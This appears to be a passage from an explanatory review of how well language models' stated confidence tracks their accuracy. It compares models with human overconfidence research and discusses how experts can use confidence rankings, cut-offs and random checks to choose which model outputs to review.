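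Rounding explains even less, because rounding to the nearest 5% changes a reported confidence by at most 2.5 points. Chat models reported a multiple of 5% for 91% of their answers, and reasoning models did so for 61%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of the time and still had a slope of only 0.18. In the small study that ranked GPT-4o first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated.

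A more serious concern is that some models may have learned the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this and had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the study, judge each response. By its judgment, 22% of responses clearly used specific table values and 51% showed no evidence of doing so. Among the responses with no evidence, the average slope was 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models, almost the same as before.

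For three of the reasoning models, though, that leaves only 35 to 45 responses each. The slope for o3 rose from 0.189 to 0.412, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because 692 of its responses showed no sign of the tables. Its slope on those was 0.177, so a model can adjust its confidence well on this task without quoting a table. We can't conclude this about DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

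Most models know a lot about how long people live, and the question specifies whether the guess must be within 1 year or 20. The poor results are therefore more informative than the good ones. Even with this information, the older chat models barely adjusted their confidence. But a model that adjusts well here may still miss a subtle gap in a proof, where nothing in the question indicates how likely the model is to make a mistake.

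### Is it only noise?

Michael and colleagues' explanation of the effect, noisy confidence, can mean two things, and LifeEval counts against one of them.

Suppose a model's stated confidence is the right probability for each guess plus a random error. Over hundreds of questions the errors average out, so the slope should be close to zero, apart from the small effect at the ends of the scale. Michael and colleagues also used settings that remove most of the random variation in a model's answers, except with o3, which didn't support them.

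The spread of the confidence ratings supports the same conclusion. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. In Merkle's formula, the points of confidence gained per point of true probability equal this correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of confidence divided by that of true probability. The chat models gained about 0.27 points, so the ratio of standard deviations must be about 0.56, which means their confidence varied roughly half as much as the true probabilities. Adding random errors to correct probabilities would have made confidence vary more than the true probabilities.

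"Noisy" can also mean that the model has poor information about its chances of success and keeps its confidence close to a default level, as people do in Moore and Healy's theory. This does predict confidence that changes too little with difficulty. GPT-4o fits reasonably well, since its average confidence was only 5 points too high. Claude Haiku 3 fits badly, because its default was near 80%, while a sensible default would be near the average true probability of 53%. Noise can explain why its confidence was insensitive to difficulty, but not why it was too high overall. Michael and colleagues agree that noise doesn't fully explain overconfidence, and suggest that models, like people, can't allow for relevant facts when they have no sign that those facts are missing.

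### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu and colleagues conclude that they are. The researchers adapted Moore and Healy's quizzes, giving GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B ten multiple-choice questions at a time and asking each model how many it had got right. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level.

They also tried a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. The model is given the ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It then answers them in a separate conversation. The table shows GPT-4o's results for four of the nine sets.

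| Questions | Accuracy when answering and estimating together | Estimated score | Accuracy when answering separately | Estimated score without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 95% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| High-school physics | 74% | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| College chemistry | 58% | 82% | 57% | 78% |
| Expert chemistry | 39% | 69% | 38% | 51% |

Across all nine sets, GPT-4o's estimates rose by about 0.5 points for each one-point rise in accuracy with the usual method and by about 0.8 points with the answer-free method. It was still overconfident on every set, even the easiest. Claude and Llama remained less sensitive to difficulty, though the answer-free method made them less overconfident.

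In Moore and Healy's experiment, students' estimates rose by about 0.9 points per point of accuracy from the hard quizzes to the easy ones, so GPT-4o looked less sensitive than people. But those students got feedback after every quiz, and their quizzes differed far more in difficulty. When people rated single answers to two-choice questions in the studies that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, their confidence rose by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points per point of accuracy. Whether models are less sensitive than people therefore depends on which human study we compare them with.

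The answer-free method can also overcorrect. GPT-4o got 36% right on 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It estimated its score at 78% when it gave the estimate along with its answers, which was 42 points too high, and at 25% when it gave the estimate without answering, which was 11 points too low. Xu and colleagues also found that models were more confident when playing an expert than when playing a layperson, although their accuracy hardly changed.

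### Making the same problem harder

Adding a distraction also varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a short passage irrelevant to the solution. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of every version from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings should have risen if the models had detected the added difficulty, but they fell by 0.18 points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.07). The title overstates this result, since Akimitsu asked for difficulty ratings and not for the probability of being right. But the experiment shows that models can fail to detect when a problem has become harder for them.

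The ratings correlated only weakly with success on the original problems (−0.19). Models got 67% right in the quarter of problems they rated easiest, 68% in the next quarter, 59% in the third and 38% in the hardest. They could pick out the hardest problems but could hardly rank the rest. The correlation may be weak partly because models use the ten-point scale differently.

Akimitsu also reports that the passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that models rated easiest, by 18 points, compared with 6 on those rated hardest. But the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on those couldn't fall. When Akimitsu looked only at problems that a model usually solved, the trend was half as large and no longer statistically significant. If the trend is real, it is worrying for anyone who skips the easy-looking problems when checking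 a model's work.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the LifeEval study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. The older models differed greatly from one another, so it is risky to assume that current ones behave like the average.

The closest test of recent models had mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, 200 new questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the best models tended to report 25% confidence, the level for a random guess, and were right more often than that. A simple hard-easy effect would have made models most overconfident on these questions.

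This is less of an exception than it seems. The answer scale defined 25% as guessing, so the right confidence for an unknowable question was easy to find. And if models beat chance, the options probably contained clues, which made the questions easier than their writer intended. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. The types differ in subject as well as difficulty, so this study can't isolate difficulty either.

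Training a model to report accurate confidence doesn't necessarily remove the hard-easy effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, models trained this way were underconfident on MATH-500, a relatively easy mathematics benchmark, and overconfident on two harder ones, MinervaMath and AIME 2026. An extra stage of training reduced both errors, and lowered the expected calibration error on MinervaMath from 23% to 12%.

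Program-generated puzzles could be a better test than LifeEval, because researchers can set their difficulty and no model can have memorised the answers. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) builds such puzzles from invented words and rules with exceptions. The harder versions use longer chains of rules and more irrelevant facts. On one type of puzzle, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 93% to about 70%. If its stated confidence fell by much less on the same puzzles, that would be stronger evidence of a hard-easy effect in reasoning than LifeEval can provide.

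Models' behaviour may also contain information about difficulty that their stated confidence doesn't. Bao and colleagues reworded each mathematics problem in seven ways and checked how often a model's answers agreed. Disagreement correlated at 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem. The correlation was still about 0.49 among problems that the model itself got right. For example, Qwen3-8B solved one problem in its original wording but in only two of the seven rewordings, and three quarters of the other models had failed it. Disagreement therefore partly reflects how hard a problem is for models in general, which is different from the chance that the model being tested got it wrong.

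## Whether a model's confidence reflects its own ability

Kruger and Dunning's claim that lack of skill itself causes poor self-judgment has only weak support in people, such as the small difference Jansen and colleagues estimated between low and high scorers. Researchers can also test the claim on models, and they can change a model's knowledge and its self-judgment separately, which is hard to do with people.

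### Why AUROC falls with ability

As with people, a model's AUROC depends partly on its ability, even if it judges its own answers as well as possible.

Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. In signal detection theory, each sentence produces a noisy impression, and the model answers "positive" if the impression is above a cut-off. D-prime measures ability as the distance between the average impressions from positive and negative sentences, in standard deviations of the noise. Researchers calculate it from the answers:

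d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d-prime is about 2.

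An ideal observer would base its confidence on how far the impression is from the cut-off. The table shows two such observers, neither of which favours one answer over the other.

| d-prime | Correct answers | AUROC | meta-d-prime | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |

With a d-prime of 2, most right answers come from strong impressions and most errors come from impressions near the cut-off, so confidence separates right answers from errors well. With a d-prime of 1, many right answers also come from impressions near the cut-off, and confidence doesn't distinguish those answers from the errors.

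Meta-d-prime is the d-prime that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d-prime gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 0.7 means the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with 70% of the model's d-prime. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating. If low skill impaired self-judgment more than the lower d-prime alone would, the M-ratio should fall along with d-prime.

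### GPT-5, DeepSeek and Mistral on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured all of this for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

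| Task | Model | d-prime | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

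AUROC mostly followed ability, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d-prime, so a drop in AUROC can be mistaken for worse self-judgment. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, but its M-ratio stayed at about 0.7. It used about the same share of its information on both tasks but had much less information on the third.

The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek's AUROC on positive and negative sentences was well above Mistral's on speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's ratings would have been more useful for finding errors, although Mistral made better use of the information it had about the sentences.

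Some of the AUROC values are also low because many right and wrong answers had the same confidence rating. Outside the first task, Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels. On the third task, its meta-d-prime was 0.86. An unbiased ideal observer with that meta-d-prime would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine confidence scale, whereas Mistral's was 0.55.

The M-ratio was somewhat higher where ability was higher, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the nine rows. But a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance in nine results from three models, and much of it comes from Mistral. Low ability may make self-judgment somewhat worse, though far less than the AUROC values suggest.

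### Where the M-ratio stops working

The method assumes a task with two possible answers, in which the same noisy impression determines both the answer and the confidence. Researchers can apply it to open-ended questions by labelling each answer right or wrong, but the assumptions may then fail. Servajean and Servajean note that some researchers avoid the method for that reason. A proof, for example, can go wrong in many ways, so it is hard to see what single scale of evidence would serve as the impression. Recent work on people also raises doubts about whether the M-ratio is fully independent of ability and of a general tendency to be confident.

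The method also needs a lot of errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, decide whether invented patients had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems related to depression. There were 45 cases, each worded three ways. On the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model got 93.5% right, which left only seven errors. Its AUROC was 0.88, but its estimated M-ratio was only 0.31.

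These two results don't fit together well. The M-ratio implies a meta-d-prime of about 1.1, and an unbiased observer at that level would have an AUROC of roughly 0.67. The mismatch probably arises because the model made only seven errors, all of them Alzheimer's cases that it attributed to depression. Nazzal rightly calls the M-ratio exploratory.

The study is more useful for showing how the model's confidence responds to evidence. Confidence fell by about 5 points when the case description left out important information, but did not fall when the evidence was contradictory. The model was underconfident overall, but in moderately clear Alzheimer's cases with some signs of depression, it was 73% confident and 44% correct. This last result is worth following up, but it comes from only three cases, each worded three ways, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

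Nazzal also tested four other OpenAI models. The least accurate, GPT-5-nano, got 71% right and had the lowest AUROC, 0.64. An unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy would reach only about 0.68, so GPT-5-nano's low AUROC is weak evidence for the Dunning-Kruger claim. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

### A shared sense of difficulty

The M-ratio measures how much of its information a model uses, but not what that information is about. A model could score fairly well by basing its confidence on how hard a question looks, without any information about its own strengths.

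In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for self-knowledge beyond this general sense of difficulty. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer a question, and the models had to reply yes or no before trying. The questions came from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. One benchmark, SQuAD, normally tests reading with questions about Wikipedia passages, but they removed the passages to make it a test of knowledge.

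Moran and Whiting's main measure, pairwise calibration, compares two models at a time. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If their confidence reflects their own abilities, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. They summarise the comparisons across all questions with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. Tau averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

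Even these small values don't show that a model's confidence reflects its own ability, because a weak model can score well just by having low confidence. A model that always predicts failure and always fails gets a perfect score on this measure whenever it is compared with a better model that predicts success and succeeds. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition math problems.

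On the knowledge benchmarks, the models' confidence judgments largely agreed on which questions were hard. The models differed mainly in the level of apparent difficulty at which they answered "no". On SQuAD, a single underlying factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence across models. Confidence on the mathematics and programming benchmarks had no such simple structure, and the statistical method's assumptions failed there.

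Shared estimates of difficulty could also help explain why models with very different accuracy, such as the four in Ghosh and Panday's study, report similar confidence. That similarity makes the least accurate models look the most overconfident.

The models' shared sense of difficulty was a limited guide to their performance. For each SQuAD question, Moran and Whiting calculated one score from the models' confidence and another from their performance, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was only 0.23 among contested questions, where between 10% and 90% of the models responded yes and between 10% and 90% answered correctly. Moran and Whiting take this to mean that the models' confidence mostly identifies questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong.

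Leaving out the extremes accounts for part of this fall. If two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.59, keeping only the cases within one standard deviation of the average on both reduces the correlation to about 0.24, even though the underlying relation is unchanged. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different cut-offs, but the drop isn't evidence that models judge contested questions by a different and worse method. Whatever the reason, their confidence is of little help on those questions. One exception was a test on MATH in which the researchers asked models that had solved a problem with extra help whether they could have solved it without it. There, the correlation hardly changed (0.36 and 0.34).

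### Solving the problem to find out

On the MATH benchmark, differences in confidence still predicted differences in performance among models of similar accuracy. The relation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median tau of 0.129, and was not statistically significant between two reasoning models. It may not be evidence of self-knowledge, because when Moran and Whiting read the responses, they found that reasoning models were often solving the problem when asked whether they could solve it.

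Moran and Whiting don't count confidence based on a trial solution as self-knowledge, because they define self-knowledge as judging one's ability without using it. A trial solution is still a good source of confidence for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right. But it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in the trial and in the final answer, and it saves no work.

They also compared each model's judgment with that of the whole group. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, they asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. The average answer of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own confidence did in six cases and equally well in the seventh. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments had an AUROC of 0.62, while the group's had 0.75. Averaging over many models also removes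 noise, so the group's average could predict better even if each model's judgments contained a little information about its own ability that the other models' judgments lacked.

Yes-or-no questions can hide what a model knows about its own ability. A model with a 95% chance of success and one with a 65% chance would both say yes, so comparing their answers would give no information. Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no questions because different companies' models use percentage scales differently. But they asked each question once, at the setting that makes answers least random, so they couldn't see whether a yes was firm or marginal. Removing the Wikipedia passages may also have left some questions ambiguous. The study is therefore good evidence that models' self-knowledge is weak in this format, but the "no signs" in its title is too broad.

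### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best evidence that models have some private information about themselves comes from a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict details of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on those facts, the second should predict the first model's answers about as well as the first does.

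Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap. When researchers changed how GPT-4o answered, without training it on any new predictions, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

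*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data or learning tendencies, not because it has access to its own states. Having each model predict both itself and the other rules out the simplest version of this objection, that one model is better at prediction overall. It doesn't rule out that a model's own habits are easier for it to learn than another model's.

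The ability was also narrow. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting features of longer outputs, such as the main character in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer under pressure from a user, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

It is also easier for a model to predict what it will answer than whether the answer will be right. A model could in principle work out its answer internally and report a feature of it, but whether the answer is right depends on the world. Binder and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues had compared how well models predicted their own success on knowledge questions with how well they predicted another model's, with mixed but generally positive results. This is some evidence that a model's confidence reflects more than a sense of difficulty shared across models,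 though the models tested were about as capable as GPT-3.

### Changing knowledge and self-judgment separately

Kruger and Dunning taught students to solve logic puzzles and found that the weakest students then judged their earlier answers more accurately. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) instead tried to train small models to judge their knowledge more accurately without changing what the models knew.

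A model answered a trivia question in one conversation and said in another whether it knew the answer. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy got one point for a right answer and one for a correct statement about whether it knew. Without the point for right answers, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrongly and saying each time that it didn't know the answer.

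The clearest result is for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy hardly changed.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Said it knew, when its answer was right | 58% | 58% |
| Said it knew, when its answer was wrong | 50% | 23% |
| Type-2 d-prime | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Type-2 d-prime applies the d-prime formula to the second and third rows. Unlike the M-ratio, it doesn't correct for ability at the task, but that matters little here because the model's ability at trivia stayed the same. The model's confidence became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

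In a second experiment, the researchers taught the same model facts about invented events, which it could not have seen before. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 1% to 52%, but its type-2 d-prime stayed at about 0.2. The type-2 d-prime rose to 0.65 only after the self-judgment training, which used ordinary trivia, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 51%.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the ability to judge one's own answers doesn't automatically come with skill, at least for recalling facts in a small model. The first estimate, 0.2, means little because the model got so few questions right before it had learned the invented facts, but the later values don't have this problem. Recalling facts is also a poor stand-in for a skill like mathematics, where a person or model that learns to find the right proof might well learn to recognise a wrong one.

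The improvement extended beyond the format used in training. When Qwen2.5 3B was allowed to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or said "I don't know" when it would have been wrong rose from 60% to 78%. The trained Qwen models all reached an AUROC of about 0.75 when the probability of a "yes" was used as their confidence.

Large commercial models answered far more questions correctly but were no better at this. GPT-5.2 got 85% of the trivia questions right and had a type-2 d-prime of 0.94, almost the same as the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% right but had a type-2 d-prime of only 0.68. It reported knowing the answer to 96% of the questions, and its reports were correct 90.7% of the time, slightly below the 93% it would have scored by claiming to know every answer.

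### What models learn from doing badly

People can use their experience of a task to correct their expectations. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. They had 164 people and two chatbots guess what 20 quick sketches showed, with each chatbot playing 30 times. Players first practised on five sketches with feedback, then predicted their score for the main round. After that round, they estimated how many sketches they had got right.

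| Player | Correct out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |

People's estimates became more accurate after the task, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini got fewer than one sketch in 20 right but estimated that it had got 14 right. This is as extreme a case of unskilled overestimation as any in the human studies, yet Gemini's confidence in its individual guesses separated right from wrong about as well as ChatGPT's did. The AUROC, which measures this separation, depends on only 28 correct guesses for Gemini and may be too high. Its 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85, however, which is entirely above chance. Gemini's confidence apparently carried some information about which guesses were better, even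 though its estimate of its overall score was far too high.

The players got no feedback in the main round, so the chatbots had only their own guesses to learn from. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tests what happens when models do learn their results. In one experiment, models received nine offers in a row to solve a programming task, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that always knew which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

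Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many offers at first. By the fifth it was accepting about half and earning more, but its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at recognising the tasks it would fail. Greater caution still raised its earnings because its confidence already ranked the tasks better than chance, and it declined more of those it ranked lowest. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident, and its earnings stayed near zero. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their stated probabilities, so their losses came mainly from those probabilities being too high.

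These models had to answer without reasoning first, since they could otherwise have solved the task before deciding. A third experiment let models reason first, because it used longer tasks that no model could complete by reasoning alone. Ten models worked on 499 software problems, and each estimated its chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better at estimating their chances than the others.

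The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on problems they would fail, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Several of the models did significantly better when they looked back at their submitted solution and estimated their chance of success again.

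## Using the human findings when choosing which model outputs experts check

Experts can review a fixed number of a model's outputs, starting with those with the lowest confidence, or they can review every output with confidence below a cut-off. The research on people suggests that using a cut-off is riskier when the work gets harder, and recent results for models suggest the same.

### A fixed number of reviews

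Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, and experts have time to review 200. If the model reports 70% confidence every time, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but the experts have no reason to prefer one output to another. They will find about 60 errors, the same as if they had picked at random.

Suppose another model always reports confidence between 97% and 100%. It is overconfident by almost 30 points, but if its wrong outputs tend to be the ones at 97%, the experts can find far more errors. The table shows how many, assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.

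| AUROC | Errors found in 200 reviews | Errors left in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 240 (30%) |
| 0.60 | 82 | 218 (27%) |
| 0.70 | 107 | 193 (24%) |
| 0.85 | 150 | 150 (19%) |
| 1.00 | 200 | 100 (13%) |

Most claims of a Dunning-Kruger effect in models are about average overconfidence. Average overconfidence doesn't matter when choosing which outputs experts check, because lowering every confidence rating by the same amount wouldn't change the selection.

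The hard-easy effect can matter, though, if the outputs include both easy and hard work. Suppose 500 of the outputs are easy, with 50 errors, and 500 are hard, with 250 errors. If the model's confidence is unrelated to difficulty or anything else that affects accuracy, experts who use it to choose 200 outputs still find about 60 errors. If they ignore the model and check 200 hard outputs, they find about 100. A model whose confidence falls slightly on hard work is a better guide than one whose confidence doesn't fall at all, but other variation in its confidence can easily hide a small drop. Experts who know which tasks are hard should use that knowledge as well as the model's ranking.

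*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking of this kind on research problems. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. The list could include only conjectures that the model assigned itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave a probability for each before spending about three weeks on them. The researchers later excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question had no clear answer.

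| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 9 (10%) |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Ranking the problems by those probabilities still gave an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with about two expected from 17 chosen at random. Someone limited to 17 attempts would therefore have done better by following the ranking, even though the probabilities were far too high.

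This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the AUROC runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. One argument solved two of the problems and another solved three, so there were about six independent successes. The size of the overconfidence may not be typical, because the model picked the problems. Selecting for high confidence tends to favor estimates that are too high, as in the forecasting example based on Erev and colleagues' work.

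The study also shows that when a computer has verified a proof, an expert still needs to check that it answers the intended question. Two of the model's other solutions were valid only because the researchers had left conditions out of their versions of the problems, so the proofs didn't answer the questions mathematicians had meant to ask. In one, the model could set a number to zero, and the equation then imposed no real condition.

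### A cut-off set on familiar tasks

A cut-off depends on the confidence levels themselves, so it can fail even when the ranking stays good. On LifeEval, the chat models had an average slope of 0.73, so their confidence would fall by only about 8 points if their accuracy fell by 30. In the invented example below, experts review every output with less than 80% confidence. They chose that cut-off based on familiar tasks, where the model was perfectly calibrated.

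| Stated confidence | Familiar tasks: outputs | Wrong | Harder tasks: outputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 35 | 300 | 60 |
| 85% | 200 | 30 | 400 | 140 |
| 65% | 100 | 35 | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Mean confidence | 90% | | 82% | |
| Unreviewed outputs | 900 | 65 (7%) | 700 | 200 (29%) |

The model ranks its outputs about equally well in both batches, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.70. But the share of errors among the unreviewed outputs rises from 7% to 29%. If the experts assumed that 95% and 85% confidence meant the same as before, they would expect 75 errors among the 700 outputs they didn't read, when there are actually 200.

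If the model's confidence had matched its accuracy on the harder tasks, its confidence in the middle group would have been 65% instead of 85%, and the experts would have had 700 outputs to review instead of 300. They might not have had time to review them all, but they would have known that the new work needed much more checking.

How badly a cut-off fails depends on the model. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average slope of 0.17, so the same drop in accuracy would lower their confidence by about 25 points. Relying on that figure for other work would be unwise, because LifeEval states the required precision in the question.

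### Random checks in each difficulty band

Experts who review only low-confidence outputs can't tell how many errors there are above the cut-off. In the example, the share of reviewed outputs that were wrong rises from 35% to 67%, which would give the experts some warning but doesn't show whether the outputs at 95% have got worse too. To find out, they have to check a random sample of those outputs.

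A fairly small sample is enough to detect a large problem. If the experts check 30 of the unreviewed outputs from the harder tasks, they should find about nine errors, compared with about two in 30 outputs from the familiar tasks. They would find six or more about 90% of the time if the true error rate were 29%, but only about 2% of the time if it were 7%. But a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Nine errors in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

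Experts need a separate sample of outputs for each level of difficulty. If only a tenth of the unreviewed outputs come from hard tasks, a random sample of 60 will contain about six of them, which is too few to show much about how the model performs on hard tasks.

Random checks find fewer errors than reviews of the least confident outputs. In the first example, with an AUROC of 0.85, experts who used 60 of their 200 reviews for random checks would find roughly 125 errors instead of 150. The random checks still seem worthwhile when a model starts on a new kind of work, because without them nobody knows whether the ranking or the cut-off still works. Once several rounds have given similar results, the experts could reduce the share of random checks.

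The experts shouldn't rely on the model to decide which tasks are hard. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments and rated their confidence and the difficulty of each task. The models' ratings were poorly calibrated, and human experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility were a better guide to which predictions the models would get right. But what is hard for people isn't always hard for models, as Bao and colleagues found with competition mathematics. A sensible compromise is to start from expert ratings and adjust the bands when the random checks contradict them.

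The dispute over trick questions in the human research applies to choosing which outputs experts check. A random sample of outputs is representative in Gigerenzer and colleagues' sense, unlike a collection of the model's most surprising mistakes. Because of linear dependency, another problem from the human research, the experts should define the difficulty bands with one set of checks and measure overconfidence with another.

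### Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Published calibration figures can't replace these checks, partly because of how benchmark makers choose their questions. For example, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* as a test of expert-level academic knowledge. According to Scale Labs (*Humanity's Last Exam*), the organisers put each submitted question to several leading models. A question with an exact answer went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions went on to review, and the final version has 2,500 questions.

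This filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions. It answers 500 with 80% confidence and gets 400 right, and answers the other 500 with 40% confidence and gets 200 right. A benchmark maker then keeps only the 400 questions the model got wrong. The model's mean confidence on those was 50% and its accuracy was zero, so its overconfidence score is +50 points.

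The model's score on the resulting test depends on why it failed those questions the first time. If each failure was bad luck and the model has the same chance on a second try, it will get about half of the questions right and look calibrated again. If it makes the same mistakes every time, it will still get none right. Later models should look less overconfident than the ones the organisers used for filtering, but only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

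The results fit this only loosely, since later models are also more capable. Scale Labs reports that the models tested for the first release got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. As of late November 2026, the most accurate model on its leaderboard got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39 points. The leaderboard's calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

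The next two models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. Question difficulty alone can't explain such a large gap between models that scored about the same on the same test. Even a benchmark that exaggerates overconfidence can therefore help someone choose between models, though it is a poor guide to how overconfident either will be on ordinary hard work. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers released an updated version that replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which would normally increase measured overconfidence even if the models stayed the same.

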